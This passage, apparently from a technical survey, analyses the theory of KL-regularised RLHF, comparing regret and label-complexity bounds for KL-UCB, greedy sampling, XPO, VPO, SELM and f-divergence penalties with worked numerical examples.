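where c is a constant, N is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and d is a variant of the eluder dimension that adds up squared uncertainties. This d can itself grow with log T, as it does for linear rewards, so the regret is sometimes closer to log² T.

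Xiong and colleagues had studied the same objective and obtained only the 1/ε² sample complexity that goes with √T regret. According to Zhao and colleagues, analyses of this kind discard the KL term. The loss in a round equals

E_πt[g] − E_π*[g] − β KL(π*‖π_t),

and earlier proofs dropped the last two terms because neither is positive. In the two-response table, if the learner overrates one response by 0.05, the first term is 0.031, the second is 0.025 and the third is 0.003. The loss is 0.003, and a proof that keeps only the first term overstates it tenfold.

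KL-UCB is still hard to run on a language model. Computing the bonus requires searching a class of neural networks for the two that disagree most, and the fourth step assumes the learner can sample exactly from a reweighted π_ref. Greedy sampling, which omits the bonus, also has a logarithmic bound, but that bound includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

### Coverage in place of a bonus

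*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) obtained the corresponding sample complexity before KL-UCB, without a bonus, by assuming that π_ref covers the responses well. Its coverage coefficient D² compares how much two candidate rewards can differ on a single response with how much they differ on average under π_ref. If two candidates nearly agree on responses from π_ref, D² limits how much they can differ on any other response.

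The learner first samples from π_ref until its estimate is accurate to within about β for every response. An error of at most β changes each probability by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4, so the policy computed from this estimate covers π* well. The learner then collects the rest of its data from that policy. Ignoring constants, the number of labels is

max(D²/β², 1/(βε)) log N,

and the same formula holds for preference feedback when the range of rewards is a constant.

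Coverage affects only the first term, which does not grow as ε shrinks, whereas in earlier bounds D multiplied the whole expression. But the first term can still dominate in practice. In the rare-response example, if only the good response's reward is unknown, D² is 1,000, because π_ref produces that response once in a thousand samples. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first stage needs about 100,000 labels and the second about 1,000, ignoring log N.

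Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for reward feedback. For β below 1/4 and ε below 1/256, every algorithm needs at least the smaller of log N/(βε) and log N/ε² labels on some problem, up to a constant. The fast rate therefore applies only when the target accuracy ε is smaller than β.

KL-UCB removed the coverage assumption, but its bound depends on the eluder dimension, which can be large for the same reason as D². Both are large when the learner has to find a response unlike any other in its data, and a KL penalty does not make that easier. In the earlier case where exactly one of N responses has reward 1, the eluder dimension is about N, and D² is N/2 if π_ref is uniform.

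### Problems with many steps

Zhao and colleagues extend KL-UCB to problems with H steps and call the result KL-LSVI-UCB. In each round, the learner works backwards from the last step, fits a function Q̂(s, a) that predicts the remaining penalised reward when it takes action a in state s, and adds a bonus to it. Its policy at each step is proportional to π_ref exp(Q̂/β). The analysis assumes realisability, and also that the values computed for one step from those of the next always lie in the learner's function class.

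The proof replaces π* with the learner's policy one step at a time. Neighbouring policies in this sequence differ at a single step, so the one-step inequality applies with the true Q in place of r*. The error in Q̂ at one step accumulates errors from all later steps, and squaring that sum introduces a factor of H². The regret is about H²d/β times a logarithm, where d is now the sum of the eluder dimensions of all H steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the extra dependence on H as a weakness.

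*Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* obtains a tight answer in an easier setting. The learner knows the rewards and can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. With K state-action pairs and an effective horizon of H steps, it needs about

K H³ / (ε max(ε, β))

samples, plus a smaller term, and no algorithm does better over a broad range of ε. If ε exceeds β, this is KH³/ε², the known rate without a penalty. If ε is smaller than β, the penalty reduces the number of samples by a factor of β/ε and leaves the dependence on H unchanged. Earlier fast rates had H⁵.

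In the paper's simulations on a small test problem with H = 40, the worst-case loss also falls as 1/√N until N, the number of samples per pair, reaches about H³/β², and as 1/N after that. But the theorem applies to learning random transitions when the rewards are known, whereas text generation has known transitions and unknown rewards. For language models, the theorem therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how many labels they need.

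### How large β must be

For a bandit with K unrelated arms, *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* comes close to determining the best possible regret for every β. The algorithm is KL-UCB with the usual bandit bonus, √(2 log(TK/δ)/n) for an arm with n samples. Ignoring constants and smaller logarithms, its regret is at most

K log² T/β when β is above √(K/T), and √(KT log T) when β is below it.

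The first bound comes from a harmonic series. An arm's squared bonus is proportional to 1/n after n samples, so its samples contribute 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about log T. Summing over K arms gives K log T, and the bonus contains the other logarithmic factor. The general KL-UCB bound would have K² in place of K when applied to K arms.

The paper also gives lower bounds of (K/β) log(β²T/K) above the threshold and √(KT) below it, except that just below the threshold the bound is smaller by a factor of log K. In the proof of the first bound, half the arms have rewards about √(K/t) above or below 1/2. After t rounds, no learner can reliably determine which are above and which are below, and its mistakes together add about K/(βt) regret per round. Summing this from round K/β² to round T gives the logarithm. Below the threshold, the proof makes one unknown arm slightly better than the rest, as in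 the classical proof for bandits without a penalty.

For K = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the threshold is √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. At β = 0.01 the expressions K/β and √(KT) both equal 10,000, so the two regimes meet there if one ignores logarithms. With logarithms included, the picture is less favourable to the penalty:

| β | K log² T/β | √(KT log T) | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 19,000,000 | 37,000 | 10,000 |
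| 0.1 | 190,000 | 37,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 19,000 | 37,000 | 920 |

Both upper bounds hold, so the smaller one applies. The logarithmic bound is smaller only when β exceeds about 0.5, fifty times the nominal threshold. The table also leaves out constants, which are about 64 in the logarithmic upper bound and less than 1/60,000 in the corresponding lower bound. The results are therefore near-tight in how regret grows with K, T and β, but they don't determine its size. The upper and lower bounds also still differ by a factor of log T.

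In the paper's simulations, with four arms and a million rounds, worst-case regret grows as √T without a penalty. With a penalty, the growth slows over time, and it slows more for larger β. The smallest positive value tested, β = 0.002, equals the threshold for that problem.

The logarithmic regime begins after about K/β² rounds. For β = 0.1, this threshold is 10,000 rounds with 100 arms and 100 million rounds with a million arms. A language model has far more than a million possible responses, so the benefit depends on structure that lets feedback on one response inform the reward estimates for others.

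### Other divergences

The same reasoning applies to penalties other than KL. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, replace the KL term with an f-divergence, defined as the average of f(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over responses from π_ref, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(x) = x log x gives the usual KL penalty. The optimal policy becomes

π*(a) = π_ref(a) h((r*(a) − λ)/β),

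where h is the inverse of the derivative f′ and λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For KL, h is an exponential. The theory requires f′ to be invertible and undefined at zero, which ensures that the optimal policy never rules out a response. KL in either direction qualifies, as do the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a mixture of KL and chi-squared. Total variation and chi-squared alone do not.

With preference feedback, the learner samples one response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, fits a reward by maximum likelihood, and adds a bonus. Its regret is about (C d/β) log(NT/δ), where C is the largest value of h′/h and equals 1 for KL. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the factor κ, which accounts for the flatness of the logistic curve, is at most about 5.

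For forward KL, which reverses the two policies in the divergence, h′/h equals the probability ratio x = π(a)/π_ref(a). In the rare-response example, the optimal policy under this penalty gives the good response about 90% of the time, 900 times as often as π_ref, so C is at least 900. For the mixture of KL and chi-squared, C is below 1, and Wu and colleagues conclude that the bound is tighter than for KL. The advantage may be tiny, because h′/h for the mixture is 1/(1 + 2x), which is close to 1 whenever some candidate reward would make a response very unlikely.

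More importantly, changing the penalty changes the optimal policy. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy in the example gives the good response 96% of the time under KL but only 0.5% of the time under the mixture. A learner has less to learn when the objective keeps it close to π_ref, so a smaller regret constant is no reason to prefer a penalty.

Wu and colleagues also propose a method without a bonus, which mainly samples responses whose probabilities would change most if the reward estimate changed. They show that the final policy's loss falls as d/T when T is large. In their simulations, with ten responses and 25 features, this method outperformed the one with a bonus, and greedy sampling was also competitive. Fast rates also exist for some preferences that no single reward generates.

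### Which regret to count

All these logarithmic bounds compare the learner with π*, which itself has regret when only the true reward counts. In the rare-response example, that regret is about 43,000 over a million rounds. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* cautions that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret might not have the best ordinary regret. When β is fixed and π* gives some probability to worse responses, no algorithm can achieve both, because small penalised regret forces the learner's policies to approach π*.

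Lowering β does not get around the problem in the worst case. A policy's ordinary regret in a round is at most its penalised regret plus β log(1/π_ref(a°)), where a° is the response with the highest reward. With K arms and a uniform π_ref, the total over T rounds is at most about

K log² T/β + Tβ log K.

As β rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Up to logarithmic factors, their sum is smallest when β is near √(K/T), where it is again of order √(KT). *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about sample complexity. A learner that uses the penalty only to approximate the unpenalised optimum to within ε needs β smaller than ε, which brings back the 1/ε² rate.

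The √T and log T rates also reflect different worst cases. Without a penalty, a bandit algorithm has regret of about K log T/Δ if every inferior arm is worse than the best by at least Δ. The √T rate comes from problems where Δ is about √(K/T), which is too small to detect within T rounds. In the penalised bound, β takes the place of Δ. The penalty makes near-ties harmless because the optimal policy divides its probability between nearly equal responses, so the learner doesn't have to determine which is better.

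Whether regret should include the KL penalty depends on what the reward leaves out. Zhao and colleagues support including it by citing the "alignment tax", the loss of abilities that a model acquired before RLHF. In one study they mention, preference training without regularisation lowered scores on mathematics benchmarks. On this view, closeness to π_ref has value beyond the reward, so maximising reward alone does not solve the developer's problem.

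The alignment tax is good evidence that the training reward was incomplete, but weaker evidence that KL divergence measures what was missing. The penalty depends only on how much the probabilities change. In the rare-response example, π* incurs a penalty of 0.643 for making a good answer common, and the penalty would be the same if that change had destroyed a useful skill. If r* already captured everything the developer cared about, the penalty would only reduce performance.

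A large β can also make low regret trivial to achieve. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, π_ref falls short of the optimal J by at most 1/(8β). With β = 12.5 this gap is at most 0.01, so a learner can get within 0.01 of the optimum without any labels by using π_ref.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the theory helps explain why RLHF needs so little data. They note that models with 52 billion and 671 billion parameters improved substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning traditionally requires. The comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because these models also had extensive pretraining, while many traditional systems learned from scratch.

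For tasks with a correctness checker, ordinary reward is the more natural measure, since a user who asks for a proof doesn't benefit from the model staying close to π_ref. The penalty can still reduce ordinary reward only slightly when good answers earn much more reward than bad ones. In the rare-response example, halving β to 0.05 cuts the optimal policy's share of bad answers from 4.3% to about two in a million, and raises K/β² only from 200 rounds to 800.

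## The case for deliberate exploration

KL-UCB finds a rare good response because it overestimates the reward of responses it has seldom sampled. Most online training samples from the current policy without this optimism, so unfamiliar responses turn up only by chance. Xie and colleagues call this passive exploration and argue that it wastes the main advantage of online feedback. People can often recognise a correct proof that they could not have written, so a model that kept proposing new proofs for them to judge might eventually exceed their abilities. But a model is unlikely to come up with such proofs by chance.

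### How long online DPO can fail

Xie and colleagues turn this intuition into a lower bound for online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy. For any β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, they construct a problem with only two responses. For every T up to

½ exp(1/(8β)),

there is a constant probability that all the policies online DPO produces in T rounds fall at least 1/8 short of the optimal J.

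The better response has reward 1 and the worse one has reward 1/2. The reference policy gives the better response with probability p = exp(−1/(8β)), and the learner chooses between two candidate policies, π_ref and π*. It starts from π_ref, so both of its samples in a round are the worse response with probability (1 − p)². Comparing two identical responses is uninformative, because the DPO loss is log 2 for every policy. Until the learner samples the better response, both candidates fit the data equally well, and it can stay at π_ref. After 1/(2p) rounds, the chance that it has not yet sampled the better response is still about 37%.

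At β = 0.05 the bound covers six rounds, too few to matter in practice. At β = 0.01 it covers about 134,000, each of which uses up a label. It doesn't apply at β = 0.1, the value both Xie and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used in their experiments.

The constant 1/8 in the exponent is loose. The better response adds half a point of reward and incurs a penalty of about β log(1/p), so it is worth finding when p is above roughly exp(−1/(2β)). If p is exp(−1/(4β)), for example, π_ref falls about 1/4 short of the optimum, and at β = 0.05 the failure can last 74 rounds instead of six. The bound is exponential because a smaller β makes rarer responses worth finding, but passive exploration finds them only as often as π_ref samples them.

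The proof relies on the assumption that the learner stays at π_ref when the data cannot separate the two candidates. This is realistic because a pair of identical responses has zero gradient and so leaves a network's weights unchanged. If the learner instead broke ties by switching to π*, it would almost certainly find the better response in the second round.

Other researchers had attributed the weakness of offline DPO to a lack of fresh samples from the current policy. In this problem the learner gets fresh samples every round and still fails. But the result is a worst case over reference policies, and doesn't show how often a real π_ref is this poor. In the earlier example, where π_ref gives the good response once in a thousand samples, the same calculation gives a 37% chance of failure after 500 rounds, a delay many projects could tolerate.

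### A second policy that looks for uncertainty

Xiong and colleagues had already proposed a form of deliberate exploration in 2023, in the first analysis of online learning under the KL-regularised objective. Their main policy π₁ is the optimal policy for the maximum-likelihood reward and does not explore. The exploration comes from the enhancer, a separate policy that supplies the second response.

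If the learner already has a diverse offline dataset, the enhancer can be π_ref. Otherwise the learner picks the policy π̃ whose reward gap from π₁ is most uncertain, subject to

β KL(π̃‖π₁) ≤ γu.

Here u is the uncertainty of the pair and γ is the radius of the confidence set, as in the proof for learning without a penalty. The left side is the penalty for moving away from π₁, and the right side measures how wrong the learner could be about the pair. A policy far from π₁ therefore qualifies only if comparing it with π₁ would be informative enough.

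With high probability, the constraint never excludes π*. The loss of π₁ relative to π* equals the error in their estimated reward gap minus β KL(π*‖π₁). Since this loss can't be negative, β KL(π*‖π₁) is at most the error, which is at most γu. The rest of the proof is the same as in the case without a penalty. The loss of π₁ is at most γ times the uncertainty of the pair that the learner compares. With linear rewards in d features, that uncertainty can stay large in only about d batches, up to a logarithmic factor, so π₁ must be close to optimal in some batch.

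The learner needs about d²κ²/ε² labels in total, where κ measures how flat the logistic curve is. Ignoring constants, with ten features, κ² = 26 and ε = 0.1, that is about 36 batches of 26,000 labels, or about 930,000 in all. The bound does not depend on how well π_ref covers the good responses.

Running the algorithm on a language model is harder, because the uncertainty of a neural network's reward estimate has no closed form. Xiong and colleagues list substitutes that developers have used for the enhancer. Anthropic compared models saved at different stages of training, and the LLaMA 2 developers varied the sampling temperature. Another option is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from π₁ and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. The resulting policy's KL divergence from π₁ is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8. All three methods make the two responses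 differ, but none measures uncertainty, and best-of-n selects responses that the reward model already rates highly.

### XPO, line by line

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, avoids estimating uncertainty at all. It starts with π₁ = π_ref and no data, and each round has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample a response y from the current policy π_t, and sample a second response ỹ from π_ref.
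2. Get a label saying which of the two is preferred.
3. Add the labelled pair to the data.
4. Set the next policy to the π in the class Π that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ) − Σ log σ(β log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))).

Both sums run over all rounds so far. At the end, the learner returns its best policy, which it can identify with validation data.

The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum, the only addition, penalises a policy for giving high probability to the responses sampled from π_ref. The weight α controls how much the learner explores. With α = 0, the algorithm is online DPO except for the source of the second response.

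It isn't obvious why making reference responses less likely should count as optimism. The explanation is that any candidate policy π is the optimal policy for some reward function, namely β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Comparisons can't detect the constant, so it can be chosen to make the average reward under π_ref zero. If this implied reward were the true one, π would improve on π_ref by

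G(π) = β KL(π_ref‖π) = β E_ref[log π_ref(ỹ) − log π(ỹ)],

where E_ref averages over responses from π_ref. G(π) is the improvement that the candidate promises. Lowering the average log-probability of reference responses by 1 raises it by β. XPO therefore looks for a policy that fits the labels and also promises a large improvement. KL-UCB adds a separate bonus to every response, whereas XPO adds a single bonus to the whole candidate.

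In the rare-response example with β = 0.1, the implied improvement is zero for π_ref and 0.313 for π*. If the first pair consists of two bad responses, both policies have the same DPO loss, so any positive α makes the learner choose π*. Its next sample is then the good response with probability 0.957. The same tie-break also solves the problem used to prove the lower bound.

The bonus can also favor a policy that overrates the rare response. Suppose the rare response is no better than the common one, and the learner is choosing between π_ref and a false policy that implies a reward gap of 1. Each comparison of the two responses raises the false policy's DPO loss, relative to that of π_ref, by 0.12 on average. The bonus lowers the false policy's objective by about 3.1α in every round, whether or not the learner uses that policy. These effects balance when the learner uses the false policy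 in a fraction of about 27α of the rounds, which is 27% for α = 0.01 and 2.7% for α = 0.001. With a fixed α, the learner would keep using the false policy at this rate indefinitely. Xie and colleagues therefore set α proportional to 1/√T, so the number of wasted rounds in this example grows only as √T.

The choice of π_ref for the second response matters too. Xie and colleagues say that if both responses come from π_t, the algorithm can fail to explore when β is small, even if π_ref has good coverage. Their guarantee also holds if the second response comes from other sources, such as any fixed policy or a uniform mixture of the policies used so far. Later lower bounds have raised doubts about XPO's sampling rule. In their own experiments, Xie and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy.

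### DPO as value estimation

The analysis of XPO works token by token. Let Q(s, a) be an estimate of the penalised reward still to come if the model adds token a to the text s and continues optimally. The value of the text itself is then

V(s) = β log Σ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/β),

and the policy that is optimal for Q gives each token the probability π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β). Taking logarithms and adding up the tokens of a response y to a prompt x gives

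β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r*(y) − V(x) + Σ [Q(s, a) − r*(s, a) − V(s′)],

where s′ is the text after token a, r*(s, a) is the reward for that step, and V is zero once the response is finished. The quantity in brackets is called the Bellman error. It is zero when the estimate at one token agrees with the reward for that token plus the estimate at the next.

DPO subtracts this expression for the losing response from the same expression for the winning one. V(x) cancels because both responses answer the same prompt, leaving the true reward gap plus a difference in Bellman errors. Fitting the labels pushes that difference towards zero. DPO thus trains an estimate of Q for every token, although the labels concern only whole responses and the learner has no separate value network.

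The identity requires deterministic transitions. If the next state is random, as in a conversation where a user replies between the model's turns, an average must replace V(s′), and the equation no longer holds for each individual response. Xie and colleagues conclude that the DPO loss is unsuitable for such problems without further changes.

The same view leads to the proof. The loss of a policy π splits exactly into two parts:

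J(π*) − J(π) = [G(π*) − G(π)] + [G(π) − (J(π) − J(π_ref))].

The first bracket is the best possible improvement minus the improvement that π predicts, and the bonus keeps it from becoming large. The second is the predicted improvement minus π's actual improvement. It equals the average error in the reward gap that π predicts between its own response and one from π_ref, which is the kind of pair that XPO samples. The remaining step is to show that a policy that predicted past pairs well can't make large errors on new ones too often.

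### What the guarantee requires

That last step depends on coverability,

C = min over μ of max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y),

where μ can be any distribution over responses. If Π contains only π_ref and π*, an equal mixture of the two shows that C is at most 2. Coverage by π_ref alone is far worse. The largest ratio π*/π_ref is 957 in the rare-response example and close to exp(1/(8β)) in the lower-bound problem.

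The theorem makes the following assumptions:

- Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a response's total reward lies between 0 and R_max.
- Transitions are deterministic once the prompt is drawn.
- Π contains π*.
- For every policy in Π and every response, |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| is at most V_max/β, for some constant V_max. For policies that reweight π_ref exponentially, Xie and colleagues expect V_max to be about R_max or less.
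- The learner minimises the objective exactly, with a value of α that depends on T, C, R_max and V_max.

XPO then finds a policy within ε of optimal after about

(V_max + R_max)² e^(4R_max) C log|Π| / ε²

labels, ignoring constants and logarithms, where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. Standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes. A more general version replaces C with a coefficient that is about d for linear problems.

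Because 1/β never appears in an exponent, β can be made very small, and the theorem then also bounds the loss in ordinary reward. But the rate is 1/ε², and Xie and colleagues leave open whether their algorithm could achieve a faster rate when β is large.

The bound is also exponential in R_max. The factor e^(4R_max) is 55 when R_max is 1 and 485 million when it is 5. By comparison, κ² is 26 for a reward gap of 1 and about 23,000 for a gap of 5. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model and note that all earlier guarantees share it. This suggests that the dependence is unavoidable but does not prove it, because a learner that compared responses of similar quality would mostly see small gaps, where labels are informative.

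If we take V_max = R_max = 1 and ignore the omitted factors, the formula gives about 19,000 labels to get within 1/8 of the optimum on the lower-bound problem. This is less than the lower bound for online DPO only when β is below about 0.012. For larger β, the theorem alone does not establish an advantage, even though the algorithm needs far fewer than 19,000 labels on this problem.

Two conditions are hard to check for language models. One is that C is small. The bonus lowers the probability of reference responses without specifying what should replace them, so a candidate that favours nonsense can appear to offer as much improvement as one that favours a brilliant answer. The learner will rule out the first candidate from the labels, but only after sampling the nonsense, and a flexible class can contain very many such candidates. Coverability limits the number of samples needed to rule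 them out, but C is large for such a class.

The other condition is that the objective is minimised exactly. For simple policy classes, the objective is convex when β is large relative to R_max. The bonus makes it non-convex when β is small, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls, which is also when exploration matters most. They described XPO as the first "practical" algorithm with a guarantee of this kind in their 2024 preprint, and as the first "simple" one in the version published in 2025.

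### VPO and SELM

Two other groups proposed very similar bonuses in the same week. Cen and colleagues' VPO (*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, 2024) fits a reward by maximum likelihood and adds a term that favours rewards under which the best policy would have a high value. Reversing the sign of that term gives a pessimistic method for offline data. Zhang and colleagues proposed the other algorithm, SELM (self-exploring language models).

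Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe both as changes to the standard online loop, in which the two responses come from the current policy. They say SELM's final bonus is the same as XPO's, which rewards the policy for assigning low log-probability to responses from π_ref. VPO's bonus has the same form but averages over a "calibration" distribution instead of π_ref.

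| Algorithm | Responses compared | Source of exploration | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xiong and colleagues | One from the best current estimate, one from the enhancer | Enhancer maximises uncertainty | d²κ²/ε² labels for linear rewards |
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from π_ref | Low log-probability on responses from π_ref | Polynomial in coverability, exponential in R_max |
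| VPO | Both from the current policy | Low log-probability on calibration responses | Linear rewards only, exponential in 1/β |
| SELM | Both from the current policy | Low log-probability on responses from π_ref | None |

The descriptions of the VPO and SELM guarantees come from Xie and colleagues, who had a competing algorithm. Cen and colleagues say their regret bound matches the standard rates for methods that estimate uncertainty explicitly. Both accounts can be true if the bound grows with T at the standard rate and the exponential factor is part of the constant. But a bound with that factor does not rule out the long delay that the lower bound establishes for online DPO.

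### Can a bonus favour familiar responses?

Li and colleagues object that bonuses of this kind can fail to produce any optimism. Their main target is the formulation they attribute to VPO and SELM, which chooses a reward r that fits the labels and also makes

max over π of J(π) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β)]

large. They write r as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the optimal policy for r. The bonus then becomes β log E_ref[π/π_ref]. The expectation is always 1, so the bonus is zero for every policy and has no effect on training.

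The problem arises because comparisons determine the reward only up to an additive constant. Adding 5 to every reward raises the bonus by 5 without changing the policy or the fit to the labels. Writing r as β log(π/π_ref) sets the constant so that the best policy's value is always zero, which leaves nothing to maximise. If the constant is instead set so that the average reward under π_ref is zero, the bonus is β KL(π_ref‖π), which is the promised improvement in XPO.

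The algorithms already include a step of this kind. SELM subtracts the average reward under π_ref, and VPO assumes that the average reward under its calibration distribution is zero. Li and colleagues accept that the losses used in practice for XPO, SELM and VPO encourage exploration. They still find an inconsistency in VPO, which uses rejected responses in place of the calibration distribution even though the average reward of those responses isn't zero. They criticize XPO only because its derivation depends on the KL penalty.

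With other penalties, the uncorrected bonus can discourage exploration. Under forward KL it becomes E_ref[log(π/π_ref)], which is XPO's bonus with the sign reversed. It is largest when π equals π_ref, so it rewards the learner for staying with responses that are already likely under the reference policy. Li and colleagues prove the same result for a broad family of f-divergences and argue that SELM's correction can't be extended to them.

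This last claim seems too strong. Let x = π/π_ref, and let f define the divergence. Subtracting the average reward under π_ref, as SELM does, turns the bonus into

β E_ref[(x − 1) f′(x) − f(x)].

Because f is convex and f(1) = 0, this is never negative, and it is zero when π equals π_ref. So the corrected bonus rewards moving away from π_ref, whichever of these penalties the learner uses.

The replacement that Li and colleagues propose, the General Exploratory Bonus, is

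β E_ref[u f′(u) − f(u)],

where u is a function of π(y) and π_ref(y) that the designer chooses. For the KL penalty, with f(u) = u log u − u + 1, this reduces to β E_ref[u − 1]. If u depends only on π(y), it has to decrease as π(y) rises and stay above 1. Choosing u = 1 − log π(y) gives the bonus in XPO and SELM, and 2 − π(y) and 1/π(y) are alternatives. In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it doesn't lower the probability of preferred ones.

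They call the bonus optimistic if it raises a response's probability more the less often past policies have sampled that response, and they prove that it does. Their analysis uses π_ref in place of the past policies, which is reasonable in early rounds but less so once the policy has moved away from π_ref. The definition also measures rarity, which isn't the same as uncertainty. A response can be rare even though the learner can predict its reward accurately from similar responses, and labeling it would then be wasteful.

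The framework leaves the choice of u open, and the alternatives differ greatly in scale. In one experiment on mathematics problems, Li and colleagues used weights ranging from 0.000005 to 50 for three versions of the bonus. Their theorem bounds neither regret nor the number of labels, so XPO's is the only one of these bonuses with a guarantee for general policy classes that avoids exponential dependence on 1/β.

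## The case for sampling from the current policy without a bonus

A learner with no exploration bonus still explores somewhat, because under a KL penalty the optimal policy for any reward estimate is random and gives positive probability to every response that π_ref can produce. Wu and colleagues prove that sampling from the optimal policy for the current estimate is enough for logarithmic regret, but their bound includes a factor that grows exponentially in 1/β.

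### The algorithm

Each round of greedy sampling has four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one response from the current policy π_t, and sample a second from π_ref. In the first round, π_t is π_ref.
2. Get a label saying which of the two is preferred.
3. Fit r̂ to all the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
4. Set the next policy proportional to π_ref(a) exp(r̂(a)/β).

"Greedy" means that the learner treats r̂ as the true reward, not that it always gives the top-ranked response. If the policy and reward classes match, the algorithm is XPO with the bonus weight α set to zero.

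### The bounded-ratio lemma

Let f be any candidate reward function with values in [0, 1], and let π_f be the policy that would be optimal if f were the true reward. The lemma extends the earlier limits on π*/π_ref to every such policy, so that for every response a,

exp(−1/β) ≤ π_f(a)/π_ref(a) ≤ exp(1/β).

This holds because the ratio equals exp(f(a)/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(f/β) over responses from π_ref. Since f lies between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and exp(1/β). Z is an average of numbers in that range, so it lies there too. The ratio is therefore between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β).

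The lemma covers mistaken candidates as well as the true reward, so it also limits how far apart two candidates' policies can be. Each is within a factor of exp(1/β) of π_ref, so they are within a factor of exp(2/β) of each other. Without a penalty there is no such limit, because a policy that always gives one response gives all the others probability zero.

### Where the exponential factor enters

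The KL-UCB proof uses optimism to replace the intermediate policy π′ with the policy the learner used. This step fails for a greedy learner because its errors can have either sign, so Wu and colleagues use the lemma instead.

With comparisons, the relevant error is in the estimated reward gap,

e(a, b) = [r̂(a) − r̂(b)] − [r*(a) − r*(b)].

Shifting r̂ by a constant doesn't change the policy, so the proof can subtract the average error under π_ref. The loss in round t is then at most

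(1/β) E[e(a, b)²], with a from π′ and b from π_ref.

By the lemma, π′ gives no response more than exp(2/β) times the probability that π_t gives it. Replacing π′ with π_t therefore costs a factor of exp(2/β), and (a, b) then has exactly the distribution of the pairs that the learner compares. The eluder dimension d limits the sum of squared errors over the rounds, as it does for KL-UCB, and the result is

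Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) d log(NT/δ).

This proof uses confidence widths, but the learner never computes them. Wu and colleagues state the theorem with a factor of exp(1/β), but their detailed proof gives exp(2/β).

| β | exp(1/β), in the theorem | exp(2/β), in the proof | Full constant, (4/β) exp(2/β + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 55 | 1,190 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 485 million | 53 billion |

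When rewards lie in [0, 1], the learner can't lose more than 2 in any round. At β = 0.1, the bound is therefore weaker than this trivial limit for at least 26 billion rounds, even if d log(NT/δ) were only 1.

The worst-case ratio can be far larger than the actual one. In the rare-response example, the learner that estimates both rewards as 0 has a squared-error term of 0.01. Multiplying this term by the largest actual ratio, 957, gives a valid bound of about 9.6, but the proof multiplies it by the worst-case ratio, 485 million.

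Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Some of it seems to be, because the rare-response problem in online DPO also affects this algorithm. While the learner stays at π_ref, both methods compare two responses from π_ref. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and ties go to π_ref, a suitably rare good response makes the worst-case regret grow almost as fast as exp(1/β). A better proof might reduce the exponent from 2/β towards 1/β, but it couldn't remove the exponential factor for every greedy learner.

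Updating the sampling policy also does nothing to tighten the bound in the proof. If both responses always came from π_ref, moving from π′ to the sampling distribution would introduce only one factor of exp(1/β). At β = 0.1, the bound would then be thousands of times smaller for a learner that never changed how it collected data. Such a learner wouldn't necessarily perform better, since these are only upper bounds, but the theorem provides no evidence that sampling from the current policy helps.

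### Removing the eluder dimension

Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, use the ratio between candidate policies to obtain a bound without the eluder dimension. For reward feedback, the regret of greedy sampling is of order

(1/β) exp(2/β) log T log(NT/δ).

The least-squares fit in round t has a total squared error of order log(NT/δ), summed over the policies of all earlier rounds. Each of those policies was optimal for some candidate reward, so it gave every response at least exp(−2/β) times the probability that π′ gives it. The average squared error under π′ is therefore at most about exp(2/β) log(NT/δ)/t, and summing 1/t over the rounds gives log T. Wang and colleagues extend the result to comparisons.

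KL-UCB's bound has d where the bound for greedy sampling has exp(2/β) log T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the smaller bound if d exceeds about 100 at β = 1, about 750 at β = 0.5, or about 6.7 billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the better guarantee shifts from greedy sampling to using a bonus as the penalty weakens.

The earlier case of a single good response among a million shows how the eluder dimension can drop out of the bound. With a uniform π_ref, the eluder dimension is about a million. But at β = 0.5, the penalty is strong enough that the learner has little to gain from finding the good response. Even the optimal policy gives that response only about seven times in a million, and a learner that never left π_ref would have a total regret of about 2 over a million rounds. The good response is worth finding only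 when exp(1/β) is comparable to a million, which means β below about 0.07. At those values of β, the exponential factor is at least as large as the eluder dimension it replaced.

### Simulations with six responses

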